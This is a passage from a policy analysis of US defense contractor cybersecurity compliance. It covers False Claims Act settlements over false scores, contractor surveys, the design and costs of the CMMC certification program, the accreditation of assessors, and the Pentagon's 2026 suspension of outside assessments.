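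| ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace | November 2026 | 13.0 | Missing controls, plans and scores |
| Johnson Controls | November 2026 | 5.0 | Inadequate plans and control of access |

The ILC case is the largest. From 2018 to 2024 the two companies allegedly billed for work on Army, Missile Defense Agency and NASA contracts while knowing they hadn't met the security requirements. Consultants told them in November 2018 and again in September 2024 that they lacked dozens of the required controls. Those findings would have meant scores of -59 and 21, according to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026), but ILC had no security plan and so couldn't calculate a score. ILC Astrospace never posted a score, and the government alleged that the companies were ineligible for some of the contracts they won.

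The government didn't allege a breach, and ILC didn't admit liability. Half of the $13 million was restitution, so ILC paid twice the loss the government claimed. A former ILC director of security brought the case after his warnings inside the company had no effect, according to his complaint. He will receive $2.35 million, and ILC apparently paid another $180,000 to settle his claim that it had fired him for complaining. He also sued a consultancy that worked for ILC and was accredited to assess contractors for the Pentagon's certification program. He has since dropped that claim, so there is no finding against the firm.

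His complaint also alleged that ILC Dover had "no organizational system" for identifying contracts that involved CUI, according to Crowell & Moring's *Two New FCA Cybersecurity Settlements Highlight The Importance Of Mastering The Basics* (2026). The 2019 audit had found the same problem in the Pentagon's contracting offices. If neither the customer nor the supplier knows which contracts involve sensitive data, the supplier will have trouble protecting it.

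The Honeywell case concerned quantum computing services, according to the National Law Review's *Another FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Signals Continued Commitment to Enforcement Priorities*. A former IT employee alleged that the company relied on a firewall that was "a smokescreen" for poor security and that it failed to report suspected breaches. Honeywell did not admit either allegation.

These cases may be a weak deterrent. The sums are small for the largest companies, though a few hundred thousand dollars can hurt a machine shop. The chance of paying also looks low. Arnold & Porter counted ten settlements over the DFARS 7012 clause in five years, while the Pentagon estimated in 2025 that more than 120,000 entities would need certification to protect CUI. In fiscal year 2025 the Justice Department recovered more than $52 million from nine cybersecurity settlements of all kinds, less than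 1% of the $6.8 billion it recovered under the Act.

The cases are also slow, so a foreign intelligence service had years to take what it wanted from the contractors' networks. The Aerojet suit has a 2015 case number and ended in 2022, and the Swiss Automation and Honeywell suits date from 2022.

Whistleblowers are less likely to help at the smallest firms. At the hacked Australian engineering firm, for example, the only person who understood the network also ran it. A larger company has more people who can see that a score is wrong, and some of them will have left on bad terms.

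Government assessors can start a case without a whistleblower, as they did with LOGZONE. The Justice Department also gives credit to companies that report their own violations. Aero Turbine and its private equity owner did so and paid about one and a half times the government's losses, instead of the usual double. That gives companies a reason to fix a bad score before someone else reports it.

### What contractors tell surveys

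Surveys cover many more companies than audits do, but the firms that fund surveys usually sell help with compliance. Around 2019, Cybersecurity Ventures' *Reality Check* reported on private assessments of contractors that knew about the DFARS 7012 clause and were trying to comply with it. None met the whole standard, and on average they had implemented 39% of the controls. It also cited a survey by the National Defense Industrial Association, a trade group, in which fewer than 60% of respondents had read the clause.

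Reported scores have since risen. CyberSheath's *2026 State of The Defense Industrial Base* (2026), which the compliance firm commissioned from a research company, reports an average score of 51 among 302 contractors. That is far better than MORSECORP's actual score but well short of the 110 that the contracts require. According to Cybersecurity Dive, only 1% of the contractors thought they were fully ready for a certification assessment, and a third thought they were at least 80% ready.

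Contractors became less confident in their scores as the scores rose. In 2024, 94% were extremely or very confident that their score was accurate, but that fell to 89% in 2025 and 65% in 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*. The survey can't explain the fall, but the settlements may have made contractors more careful, and preparing for outside assessments probably taught many of them what the requirements meant. In either case, the earlier confidence was misplaced, and 65% is the more believable figure.

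Other surveys still find high confidence among contractors. In Kiteworks' *273 DIB Contractors Reveal CMMC 2.0 Readiness Gaps*, 96% believed their score would stand up to scrutiny, but only 29% had both a current score on file and a cloud platform with federal approval. Kiteworks treats the difference as a lack of evidence. This interpretation is partly a sales pitch, since a company that keeps its drawings on its own servers may not need an approved platform. The two surveys also asked different questions, so their confidence figures aren't comparable.

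Outside assessments are a somewhat better test of compliance. In CyberSheath's survey, 63% of the contractors that had been through one said they passed on the first attempt, according to MeriTalk. Those companies had volunteered early and nearly all had paid for help, so the rest of the industry would probably do worse.

### Compliance and theft

Audits, settlements and surveys measure whether companies followed the rules, but they don't show whether foreign spies stole less data from the companies that did. The standard very likely helps against an intruder like the one in Australia, but it is harder to say whether it does much against the best state hackers.

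The Pentagon has some of the data it would need to compare contractors' scores with their breaches. It keeps the scores in one database and the incident reports at the Defense Cyber Crime Center. But the scores are unreliable, as LOGZONE's shows, and the incident reports may be worse. From March 2015 through June 2018, only 126 contractors reported incidents, 248 in all, or about 75 a year. Even the lowest assumption behind the 2013 rule implied more than 3,000 a year. Officials may have overestimated the number of breaches, but it is at least as likely that most companies didn't notice theirs or didn't report them.

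Even the companies that reported incidents often couldn't say what they had lost. In 84 of the incidents, they didn't know whether personal information had been exposed, even though it ought to be easier to recognize than a sensitive engineering file.

The reports would also bias any comparison against the companies with better security. A contractor that keeps good logs will notice intrusions that a careless one misses, so it will report more and appear less secure. To avoid this, the Pentagon would have to use scores that its own assessors have checked, and find thefts in ways that don't depend on the victim noticing, such as searching a random sample of networks for intruders or learning from intelligence what foreign services have obtained.

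## The design of the certification program, 2019 to 2025

The Pentagon announced the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2019 because it no longer wanted to take contractors' word that they were protecting its information. In July of that year, its inspector general reported weaknesses on all nine contractor networks that auditors tested. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) describes the program as a response to that report. DoD OIG's *Audit of the DoD's Process for Authorizing Third-Party Organizations* (2025) reports that in December 2019 Congress ordered the Pentagon to produce a "consistent, comprehensive framework" for contractors' cybersecurity by February 1, 2020.

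The government has its own assessors, in a Defense Contract Management Agency center known as DIBCAC. By October 2024 they had assessed 357 entities, including the major prime contractors. They could not realistically assess every contractor that holds controlled unclassified information (CUI), so CMMC uses private firms for most of the work.

For most companies, CMMC only checks whether they meet security requirements they had already accepted, which are the 15 basic safeguards for federal contract information (FCI) and the 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171 for CUI. A company without the CMMC status that a contract requires can't win that contract.

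### Two versions

The Pentagon published the first version as an interim rule in September 2020, with a five-year phase-in starting that November. The same rule introduced the compliance scores that some contractors later misreported. The rule drew about 750 comments. Companies found the framework complicated and its requirements too numerous, and small businesses worried about paying outside firms to assess them. The Pentagon began a review in March 2021, and in November it announced a simpler, three-level program that followed existing federal standards more closely.

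Officials needed almost four more years and two rules to put the new version into contracts. The program rule, the Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), defines the Levels and the assessments and took effect in December 2024. The procurement rule, which lets contracting officers require a Level in a contract, took effect on November 10, 2025. Under the original plan, the phase-in would have ended that month.

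### The three Levels

| Level | Information | Requirements | Who assesses | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | FCI | 15 basic safeguards | The company itself | Every year |
| Level 2, self-assessed | CUI outside the defense categories | 110 in NIST SP 800-171 | The company itself | Every 3 years |
| Level 2, certified | Defense-related CUI | The same 110 | An outside assessor | Every 3 years |
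| Level 3 | CUI tied to critical programs or high-value assets | The same 110, plus 24 from NIST SP 800-172 | DIBCAC, after an outside assessor has certified Level 2 | Every 3 years |

The program office that needs the work chooses the Level, and the contracting officer writes it into the solicitation. At Level 2, the category of CUI determines whether a contractor can assess itself or needs an outside assessor. Contractors generally need an outside assessor for the categories that the government's registry groups under defense, such as controlled technical information and naval nuclear propulsion information. These defense categories must be very common, since officials expected the great majority of entities at Level 2 to need an outside assessor.

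Officials chose the 24 extra requirements for Level 3 from the 35 in NIST SP 800-172, a standard for resisting advanced persistent threats, which are skilled, patient attackers who usually work for a state. DIBCAC's assessors concentrate on the 24 but can recheck some of the 110 Level 2 requirements.

A company must have every system that will hold or transmit the information assessed, but it can keep the information in a separate part of its network, called an enclave, and have only that part assessed. This is cheaper, and it gives a thief fewer places to find the information, provided that engineers don't email it to someone outside the enclave. Each assessment has a ten-character identifier, which the company gives the Pentagon when it bids. The contracting officer uses the identifier to check the company's status before awarding the contract and again before extending it.

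Every year, a company official must affirm in the Pentagon's database that the company still meets the requirements, or its status lapses. The draft procurement rule called this person a "senior company official," and several companies objected to "senior." One respondent wanted the phrase removed unless the Pentagon added a legal safe harbor. The Pentagon changed the title to "affirming official," but the definition still refers to the senior official responsible for compliance. The companies' objection is understandable, because a false affirmation could become evidence under the False Claims Act, as false scores have.

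The Pentagon relies on these affirmations for most of the time between assessments. The draft procurement rule would have required companies to report any "lapses in information security" within 72 hours. Respondents asked what counted as a lapse, and the Pentagon dropped the requirement, reasoning that incident reports and yearly affirmations were enough. A requirement that vague would probably have produced many trivial notices. But without it, the Pentagon won't know that a company's security has weakened unless the company updates its affirmation or reports a breach.

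### Passing with gaps

At Level 1, a company must meet all 15 requirements. At Levels 2 and 3, it can win a contract without meeting every requirement if it scores at least 80% of the maximum and meets certain critical requirements. The minimum score at Level 2 is 88 out of 110, so a machine shop that met 94 requirements but scored 70 would fail.

A company that passes with gaps receives a conditional status. It must list the gaps in a plan, close them within 180 days and have a second assessment confirm the fixes. Its status then becomes final and lasts three years from the date of the conditional status. If the company misses the deadline, the conditional status expires and the Pentagon can use its ordinary remedies for a broken contract.

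This is much stricter than the DFARS 7012 clause, which doesn't limit the gaps in a company's plan of action. Some respondents wanted similar leeway for problems that appear after an assessment, such as when a company changes its network. Officials allowed "operational" plans of action for some of these problems but refused to extend the conditional status to them.

### What subcontractors need

The Level a subcontractor needs depends on the prime's Level and on the information the subcontractor will handle on its own systems:

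| Prime contractor's requirement | Subcontractor handling only FCI | Subcontractor handling CUI |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Level 1 | Not applicable |
| Level 2, self-assessed | Level 1 | Level 2, self-assessed |
| Level 2, certified | Level 1 | Level 2, certified |
| Level 3 | Level 1 | Level 2, certified |

Suppose a prime contractor is developing a missile seeker under a Level 3 contract. It sends controlled drawings to a company that will machine the housing, so that company needs an outside assessor to certify it at Level 2. A second company will transport test equipment and receives only a non-public delivery schedule, which is FCI, so it can assess itself at Level 1. If the machining company sends a drawing to a plating shop, the plating shop needs outside certification too.

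None of these subcontractors needs Level 3. That level adds 24 requirements to the basic 110 because skilled state hackers want this kind of information, but the machining company could hold part of the same design and meet only the 110. The table sets minimums, so the prime could demand more, but few small suppliers could afford it. Officials estimated that meeting the 24 would initially cost a small company $2.7 million. This gap matters because Chinese hackers had reportedly begun to concentrate on subcontractors by 2013. The prime can reduce the risk by sending the machining company only the drawings it needs.

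Primes also asked what would happen to them if a subcontractor didn't comply. The Department of Defense replied that it doesn't indemnify primes against their subcontractors. A prime may have to give the contracting officer the identifiers for its subcontractors' systems as well as its own, which could give the department at least a partial list of the companies that hold its data.

Foreign suppliers must also comply. If the Australian engineering firm that lost F-35 data handled defense-related CUI under a new Pentagon program today, it could need a certificate from an outside assessor. To get one, it would at least have to change its "admin/admin" login.

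### Service providers and off-the-shelf products

Many small companies rent their email and storage and pay another firm to run their computers. A provider's systems become part of the company's assessment if they handle FCI or CUI for it. Cloud providers that hold CUI must still meet the FedRAMP requirement in the DFARS 7012 clause.

A managed service provider, which administers a customer's computers remotely, might never store a drawing but could hold the passwords to every machine that does. The program rule has a category for systems that protect those holding CUI, so an assessor has a reason to examine the provider's work.

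Companies can struggle to prove what their providers do. According to a complaint to the inspector general's hotline, DIBCAC's assessors asked a firm for evidence about controls its cloud provider was responsible for, but the firm wasn't allowed to download it. The complaint is only an allegation, but a machine shop with a large cloud provider could easily face the same problem.

Contracts solely for commercially available off-the-shelf products, such as standard laptops, are exempt. Other commercial products and services aren't, even in small purchases. The exemption mostly makes sense, because a company that sells the Pentagon the same laptop it sells everyone else doesn't need technical drawings from it. But it also covers products that contractors rely on for security. RSA, whose stolen data may have helped the hackers who attacked Lockheed Martin in 2011, could presumably sell its login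 devices to the Pentagon under the exemption.

Program offices can also ask senior acquisition officials to waive CMMC for a purchase or a class of purchases when the requirement would hamper competition or delay something urgent. A waiver removes only the assessment, so the company still has to meet the security requirements.

### The planned rollout

The Pentagon planned to introduce the program in four phases over three years, to give itself time to train assessors and companies time to prepare:

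| Phase | Planned start | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | November 2025 | Self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2 |
| Phase 2 | November 2026 | Outside certification at Level 2 |
| Phase 3 | November 2027 | Government certification at Level 3 |
| Phase 4 | November 2028 | CMMC in all applicable contracts |

Phase 1 started on time, but the Pentagon suspended the move to Phase 2 in July 2026.

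The Department of Defense expected the procurement rule to affect 1,104 small entities in the first year, 5,565 in the second, 18,554 in the third, and a total of 229,818 by the fourth. Nearly nine in ten of these small companies would have first faced the requirement in Phase 4, so the rollout was less gradual than it looks.

The Pentagon's own staff also needed training, because program offices have to choose the right Level for each contract. Officials told GAO they would like 70% of the relevant staff to take the new training courses within a year of the program's start. For the introductory course, that would be about 113,000 people. By September 2025, seven months after the course opened, 267 had finished it.

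### What an assessment costs

Officials estimated that an outside Level 2 assessment would cost a small company $101,752:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Preparing for the assessment | $20,699 |
| Taking part in it | $45,509 |
| Reporting the results | $2,851 |
| First affirmation | $1,459 |
| Outside assessor's fee | $31,234 |
| Total | $101,752 |

Two more yearly affirmations bring the estimated three-year cost for a small company to $104,670. The assessor's fee, which covers 120 hours of work by a three-person team, is less than a third of that. Most of the rest pays for 126 hours of a company director's time and 176 hours of outside help at $260 an hour, so the company would pay its consultants more than its assessor.

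Self-assessment is cheaper, at $34,277 for a small company at Level 2 and $5,977 a year at Level 1. A larger company would pay $112,345 for an outside Level 2 assessment, only about 10% more than a small one, so small companies bear a much higher cost relative to their size.

The Level 2 estimates leave out the cost of meeting the 110 requirements. Officials assumed that companies had already met them, because contracts had required it since the end of 2017. It is reasonable to exclude the cost of an old rule when estimating the cost of a new one. But this makes the estimates less useful to a company deciding whether to stay in the defense market, because the audits and settlements suggest that many companies still had much of the work to do.

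Officials did count the cost of the security work at Level 3, where the 24 requirements are new. They estimated that a small company would pay $9,050 for the assessment, $2.7 million to put the requirements in place, and $490,000 a year to maintain them. Level 2 security surely costs far less, but a company starting from very little would probably still spend more on it than on the assessment, though by a smaller margin.

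The assessment alone averages about $35,000 a year over three years, a large expense for a machine shop. In 2013, officials estimated that a shop with $3 million in sales would spend $15,000 a year on all its computer security.

The Pentagon offers small companies free help. By July 2025, 21,535 companies had joined Project Spectrum, which provides training and advice and helps with the paperwork. The National Security Agency offers some contractors threat intelligence and checks for weaknesses in their networks. Industry representatives told GAO that such programs are generally helpful, but a company still has to pay for its assessment.

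Officials never estimated how many thefts the program would prevent. In the procurement rule, they justified the program by citing an estimate that malicious cyber activity cost the US economy $57 billion to $109 billion in 2016, but much of that was unrelated to defense. Their better argument was that the DFARS 7012 clause gave the Pentagon no way to verify a contractor's security before awarding a contract.

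One respondent asked whether the Pentagon could use spot checks instead of certification, and officials answered that the program rule didn't allow them. Spot checks would have been much cheaper and might have deterred a good deal of false reporting, but most companies would still have received sensitive drawings before anyone checked their networks. Whether certification is worth the extra money depends largely on how many companies would ignore the requirements until an inspector arrived.

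### Accrediting the outside assessors

A nonprofit called the Cyber AB authorizes the outside assessors, known as C3PAOs. It has had a contract with the Pentagon since November 2020, under which the Pentagon pays it nothing. Firms that want to become assessors pay it application and activation fees.

At the time of the inspector general's audit, a firm had to meet 12 requirements before it could assess contractors. The Cyber AB checked ten of them, including the firm's finances, insurance, foreign ownership and process for handling appeals. The firm also had to sign a code of conduct and have a certified assessor on its staff or under contract. The Pentagon's program office ran its own background check, and DIBCAC assessed the firm's network against the 110 security requirements. A firm failed if it missed any of the 110, which was a stricter standard than the one for the contractors it would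 assess.

Individual assessors need training and exams too. They qualify first as a certified professional, who can work on an assessment under supervision, and then as a certified assessor, who can decide whether a company meets a requirement. A team leader also needs five years of experience in cybersecurity, five in management and three in assessment or auditing.

Companies choose and pay their own assessors, much as they do their financial auditors. An assessor with a reputation for failing companies may lose customers to a more lenient one. The code of conduct forbids conflicts of interest, and the program rule requires a certified assessor who wasn't on the team to review each assessment. These safeguards reduce the problem but don't remove the incentive to be lenient.

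In January 2025, DoD OIG reported on 11 of the 48 firms that the Cyber AB had authorized by September 2023. For two, the Cyber AB had no signed agreement or code of conduct, possibly because it lost the files when it changed computer systems. At four firms, the person responsible for quality control wasn't certified. The Cyber AB's chief executive said it hadn't strictly enforced this requirement because it didn't think the job needed technical skills. The Pentagon's program office said it had explained the requirement, but it had done so only verbally.

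The Cyber AB also had a weak method for checking whether a firm really employed its assessors and quality control leads. When told that someone was on staff, it asked for the person's business email address and checked that the format matched the firm's other addresses. The auditors pointed out that someone who has left a firm may still have a working address.

They also watched DIBCAC assess three candidate firms and thought two of them should have failed. The dispute was over a requirement to disable accounts after a set period of inactivity. One firm, which had two employees, hadn't set a period. The other had a rule for individual accounts but none for group accounts, which several people share. DIBCAC's parent agency accepted the criticism about the first firm but rejected the criticism about the second, because that firm's cloud system didn't allow group accounts.

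The auditors didn't show that any firm had wrongly certified a contractor, and the 11 firms weren't a random sample. The missing documents matter less than the email check, which would have been easy to fool. The disagreement over inactive accounts is the most worrying for contractors. If government assessors and auditors can watch the same assessment and disagree, 92 private firms will almost certainly disagree too, and a company could win or lose a contract depending on which firm it hired.

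The Pentagon's chief information officer argued that the program already has a safeguard, because the Cyber AB must comply with an international standard for accreditation bodies, which includes a review by its peers. DoD OIG wasn't satisfied, because the Cyber AB didn't have to comply until December 2026 at the earliest, and the standard doesn't cover the steps that the Pentagon and DIBCAC carry out. The program office also admitted that it didn't check the Cyber AB's authorization records for accuracy.

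The Pentagon accepted some of the criticism. It said that every firm would need fresh authorization before assessing contractors under the new rules, and DIBCAC agreed to review a quarter of its assessments of candidate firms from the previous two years. The final program rule also settled who can do quality control. But an undated DoD OIG list shows eight of the ten recommendations as still open.

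### Whether there are enough assessors

By December 2025 there were 92 authorized firms and 633 certified assessors, 290 of whom could lead a team. Another 28 firms were in the last stages of approval. Whether that is enough depends on which of the Pentagon's forecasts is right.

In the 2024 program rule, officials expected outside assessors to complete about 2,600 assessments in the second year. At 120 hours for a small company and 200 for a larger one, each of the 633 certified assessors would have a manageable workload of about 580 hours that year. But the 2025 procurement rule implies that 118,289 entities will eventually need an assessment every three years. At the same rates, each assessor would have to work about 9,100 hours a year, more than the 8,760 hours in a year. The 1,339 certified professionals could do some of the work, but even if none of them were also assessors, everyone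 would still need to work about 2,900 hours a year.

The larger forecast is probably much too high because it makes generous assumptions about bidders and subcontractors. In 2024 officials expected only 8,350 medium and large entities to need outside certification, while the 2025 figures imply about 37,900. But even if the 118,289 figure is three times too high, each certified assessor would have about 3,000 hours of work a year. The planned phases gave the industry until November 2028 to grow, and a paying market would have attracted more firms, but it would have needed to attract many.

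GAO found that the Pentagon had never documented how it would handle a shortage of assessors. Officials said that such factors were outside the Pentagon's control and that they hadn't known they needed to document them. They believed they could manage a shortage with waivers. GAO disagreed, because waivers don't increase the number of assessors and using many waivers would defeat the purpose of the program. Under the Pentagon's guidance, waivers also aren't appropriate for work that must go to contractors cleared to hold classified information.

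The auditors raised two other risks. Small companies might leave the defense market because of the cost of certification. The people who run the training also said that updating courses and exams could take up to a year after the Pentagon adopts the third revision of SP 800-171, which NIST published in May 2024. GAO recommended that the Pentagon assess all these risks and plan for them. The Pentagon agreed, and four months later it suspended Phase 2.

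## The suspension of outside assessments in 2026

Phase 1 of the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) began on November 10, 2025, when Pentagon contracts started to require self-assessments. In 2026, a few program offices went further and asked for outside certification at Level 2 before Phase 2, which was due to require it from November 10, 2026.

On July 13, 2026, the Pentagon suspended that deadline. Two memos, one from Kirsten Davies, its chief information officer, and one from Michael Duffey, the under secretary in charge of acquisition, placed every future CMMC milestone "in abeyance until further notice," according to National Law Review's *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements* (2026). The chief executive of CyberSheath, the compliance firm, said "It was definitely a surprise" in Washington Technology's *CMMC suspension caught industry off guard,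 but the reasons did not* (2026).

Davies also set up a task force to review the whole program in 60 days, and the Pentagon asked companies for comments by August 14. Its seven questions, listed in SBA Office of Advocacy (2026), included which costs were the most prohibitive, which security controls reduced risk the most, and how the Pentagon could cut costs "without degrading the protection of federal data."

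Davies said on September 9 that the Pentagon had received over 1,100 responses, running to more than 10,000 pages, and that its meetings around the country had drawn over 3,000 people (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*). She added that humans were reading all of the responses, and that more than half of the respondents favored putting Phase 2 on hold and seeking "some level of reform." This is weaker evidence of support for the pause than it sounds, because none of the seven questions asked about it. Officials must have inferred people's views from their other answers, and a company could want reform without wanting to drop outside assessments.

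The Pentagon made the suspension more formal without waiting for the task force. On September 3, John Tenaglia, its head of contracting policy, issued a class deviation that put the suspension into the text contracting officers must follow. Ending the suspension will therefore take a new instruction as well as a decision.

### What remains in force

Contractors still have to meet the same security requirements as before July. DFARS 7012, the clause that protects controlled unclassified information (CUI), still applies, as do NIST SP 800-171 and the 15 basic safeguards for less sensitive contract information. The Department of War's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Procedures* (2026), an attachment to the implementing memo, says the Pentagon will enforce the standard through self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2 and "select Government-led assessments."

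Contracting officers must take outside Level 2 certification and Level 3 out of open solicitations. For existing contracts, they must remove the requirement before the next option period or at the next scheduled administrative change. The loss of Level 3 is easy to overlook, because most of the argument has been about small firms and private assessors. But Level 3 covers the programs that skilled state hackers want most. (It would have been hard to keep, because it builds on an outside Level 2 certificate.)

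Program offices can still require "additional cybersecurity protections" where the law allows. The Pentagon still offers contractors free help, and fraud cases continue. Legal 500 dates the $13 million ILC settlement to November 3, almost four months into the pause.

During the pause, a machine shop that finishes a part from a controlled drawing has the same duties as before, but no outsider will check that it meets them unless a customer insists or the government picks the shop for an assessment. The government is unlikely to pick any given shop, since its assessors can reach only a small share of contractors.

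### The Pentagon's reasons

Davies gave two main reasons for the suspension, cost and a shortage of assessors, and said both were pushing small companies and newcomers out of defense work (MeriTalk, *DOD CMMC Task Force Seeks Industry Input on Cybersecurity Reforms*, 2026). In her memo, she called the program "structurally incompatible" with the need to expand the industrial base quickly (quoted in Ramish and Prince, *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks*, 2026). Duffey said the Pentagon couldn't expect industry to build fast while it was "drowning in peacetime paperwork" (Lopez, *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*, 2026).

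Davies cited recent reports from the Small Business Administration (SBA), the federal agency that supports small firms, as evidence on cost. On the day of the suspension, SBA (2026) estimated that compliance could cost a small firm up to about $593,800 if it needed an outside assessment and about $388,600 if it could assess itself. The Pentagon had estimated that an outside assessment would cost roughly $102,000.

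Most of the difference comes from the cost of meeting the 110 requirements, which SBA counted and the Pentagon left out. *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that some critics confuse the cost of the assessment with the larger cost of meeting the standard.

The pause removes only the assessment. By SBA's figures, a small firm that holds CUI would save about $205,000, a little over a third of the total, but would still face a bill of up to $388,600. By the Pentagon's figures, the saving is about $67,000. The remaining cost is for security that contracts already required, so SBA's estimate is also evidence that many firms had never put it in place.

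SBA also claimed that Phase 2, if launched on time, would have required more than 120,000 small businesses to seek compliance. This looks wrong in two ways. The Pentagon's latest forecast had about 125,000 entities of all sizes at Level 2, only about 85,000 of them small. The Pentagon also expected the rule to affect only 5,565 small entities, across all Levels, in the year beginning in November 2026.

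Davies said there weren't enough assessors to do the work needed by November. SBA counted about 100, but it must have meant assessment firms, because the Cyber AB, which accredits them, reported over 110 firms and over 1,100 certified assessors in August, up from 633 assessors the previous December. With that many assessors, the work the Pentagon had forecast in 2024 for the program's second year would have come to about 330 hours per assessor, but the full program would still have required an impossible 5,200 hours per assessor each year. So the Pentagon had a real problem for 2028 and a much less serious one for November 2026, unless demand was running well ahead of the Pentagon's schedule. It may have been, because some primes wanted certificates early.

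By September Davies was also arguing that "compliance doesn't equal security" and that a check on one day is little evidence of security the next. That limit applies to any inspection, but a company's own yearly affirmation is also a snapshot, and a less reliable one. She added that CMMC did not address protecting the machinery on a production line. This criticism is fair, since the program is about stolen data and an attacker could also stop a factory.

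### Whether cost drives firms out

Lyndon Lattie, who runs a five-person company called SmartCert, testified at a House small business subcommittee hearing on November 18 that the company had been quoted just under $200,000. The quote covered preparing for a Level 2 assessment, paying the assessor and making any fixes needed to pass, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*. That is almost $40,000 per person. The total is a third of SBA's figure and about twice the Pentagon's, which is roughly what one would expect for a tiny firm with some fixes to make.

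Allison Giddens, co-owner of Win-Tech, a precision manufacturer in Georgia, was more worried about her suppliers. Firms that do specialized work such as heat treatment need technical information, and if they can't meet the security requirements, she said, "we risk losing essential manufacturing capabilities." A heat treater with mostly civilian customers could drop its defense work.

During the rulemaking, industry asked the Pentagon to say that companies could recover the cost of reassessments, and the Pentagon declined. A contractor on a cost-reimbursement contract may be able to charge these costs to the government, while one on a fixed-price contract has to build them into future bids. A newcomer has to cover them before it can win any contract. CSIS points out that this favors established contractors whose networks already comply.

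It is therefore plausible that cost keeps some firms away, but the evidence on how many is thin. SBA said that several small businesses had considered leaving, which doesn't show that any left (PilieroMazza's *SBA Commends DoW CMMC Suspension*). Its Office of Advocacy had long told the Pentagon that its cost estimates were too low, and in March 2026 it held a roundtable to ask firms what certification had cost them (announced in SBA Office of Advocacy's *Department of War Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program Small Business Impacts* (2026)). A proper test would compare firms that stopped bidding after November 2025 with similar firms whose contracts didn't involve CUI. Firms that never bid because of the cost would be harder to find.

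### The case for outside assessments

In its August 14 response, the Cyber AB (2026) argued that the Pentagon can check its contractors in only three ways: letting them vouch for themselves, which has failed; inspecting them with its own staff, which it can't do on the necessary scale; or using accredited private firms. About 2,000 contractors had earned Level 2 certificates since early 2025, and the Cyber AB wanted those certificates to keep their value under any new version of the program.

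The Cyber AB has an obvious interest in outside assessments because it is the program's only accreditation body, and it warned that the assessment industry would probably not survive another long halt. Assessors trained at the Pentagon's invitation and at their own expense, and contractors that paid for a certificate lose part of the advantage they bought. But past cases support the first step of the argument. The false scores at MORSECORP and LOGZONE came from a system that relied on self-assessment, even with the threat of fraud suits.

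The Cyber AB had to meet the same 110 requirements and pass a government assessment. It also admitted in its response that its own self-assessments "lacked the necessary rigor" because staff who report a problem to their bosses may appear to be reporting their own failure. This is good evidence for outside checks, since the Cyber AB knew the standard better than almost anyone.

It was less helpful to its own side on cost. The Cyber AB argued that about 80% of assessment firms are small businesses themselves and have largely met the requirements "without complaint." These are cybersecurity companies, though, so a machine shop would find it much harder. The Cyber AB said that it could hardly have done the work alone and had to hire an outside provider, rent a special government version of Microsoft's cloud and pay for a practice assessment. (It blacked out the amounts in the public version.)

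Its proposals for making certification cheaper are modest. The minimum number of certified assessors per assessment would fall from three to two. If that cut the assessor's fee by a third, a small company would save about $10,000. Assessors would no longer need a government background investigation, which takes months and slows recruitment. Companies that change their networks would have only the changes assessed. A significant change now requires a whole new assessment, which gives certified companies a reason to put off improving their security. The Cyber AB conceded that none of this would "drastically reduce costs," because most of the expense comes from the standard itself.

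Some contractors' groups that don't sell assessments also opposed a long delay. The Professional Services Council, a trade association of government contractors, wanted the Pentagon "to improve execution, not to postpone or weaken the requirements," according to Secureframe (2026), a compliance software company. Universities had different concerns. EDUCAUSE, their information technology association, asked for more flexible requirements and better access to the Pentagon's compliance experts (Cummings, 2026, *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review*).

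Davies acknowledged the assessors' basic question of how the Pentagon would know that contractors were following the rules. "This is still something that we need to resolve," she said.

### The dispute over marking

The number of firms and computers that CMMC covers depends on what the government labels as CUI. Suppose a program office sends out 200 documents and marks them all as CUI, though only five contain controlled details. The prime contractor passes the documents to ten suppliers, only two of which need those five. All ten now hold marked information and need Level 2, which also applies to every email account, laptop and backup drive that handles any of the documents. With accurate marking, eight of the suppliers could have stayed at Level 1 or outside the program.

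Witnesses at the November hearing said that companies secure entire data packages when only a small part needs it. Unclear marking has a similar effect, because a supplier that can't tell whether a drawing is controlled must either treat it as controlled or risk breaching its contract. CSIS found that primes have been imposing Level 2 on small subcontractors whose current work involves no CUI, in case the primes need to share some later. It compares this to an insurance policy for the prime, with the subcontractor paying most of the premium.

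In a LinkedIn post, Davies's office acknowledged complaints that the Pentagon's own "inconsistent" marking causes friction. Officials' incentives probably explain much of the inconsistency. An official who marks too little may be blamed for a leak, while the burden of marking too much falls on companies the official may never deal with. Yet the inspector general's 2019 audit found that Pentagon offices often failed to mark CUI at all. Both problems can be common because both come from people labeling documents without clear guidance or much time.

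Companies asked the Pentagon to enforce portion marking, which means labeling each paragraph, drawing or table separately, as the government does in classified documents. They also wanted standard guidance on common types of data, so that different offices would label the same kind of drawing the same way. Giddens proposed letting subcontractors ask the government directly whether something is CUI and get an answer by a fixed deadline. At present, a third-tier subcontractor has to send its question up through every company above it.

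According to Lattie, the task force concluded that clearer marking has "the greatest potential to narrow the number of companies" facing these costs. That is probably right, and clearer marking is cheaper than most alternatives. But it would do little for the heat treater, who needs the drawing. Giddens told the subcommittee that prime contractors often tell her to share only what a supplier needs, but that engineering drawings can't be split up without losing critical details.

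Narrower marking also carries a security risk that the witnesses didn't discuss, at least in MeriTalk's report. If officials release more fragments without protection, a spy could piece more of them together into a secret, which was the danger with the files stolen from the Navy's contractor in 2018. Portion marking makes this worse unless someone also reviews what the unmarked pieces reveal together.

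### Shared secure environments

For suppliers that do need controlled drawings, Lattie and Dave Dimlich, president of the IT reseller SD3IT, proposed secure online environments run by a prime contractor or the government, which would keep the drawings on its own approved servers. A machine shop would log in and work with the drawings there without storing a copy on its own network, so it would have far less to secure. The Cyber AB made the same suggestion even though it would reduce demand for the assessments its members sell, so this recommendation counts for more than its others.

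The existing rules let a prime arrange this for a subcontractor, but they leave it to the prime's goodwill. The proposal would make it a service that small firms could count on.

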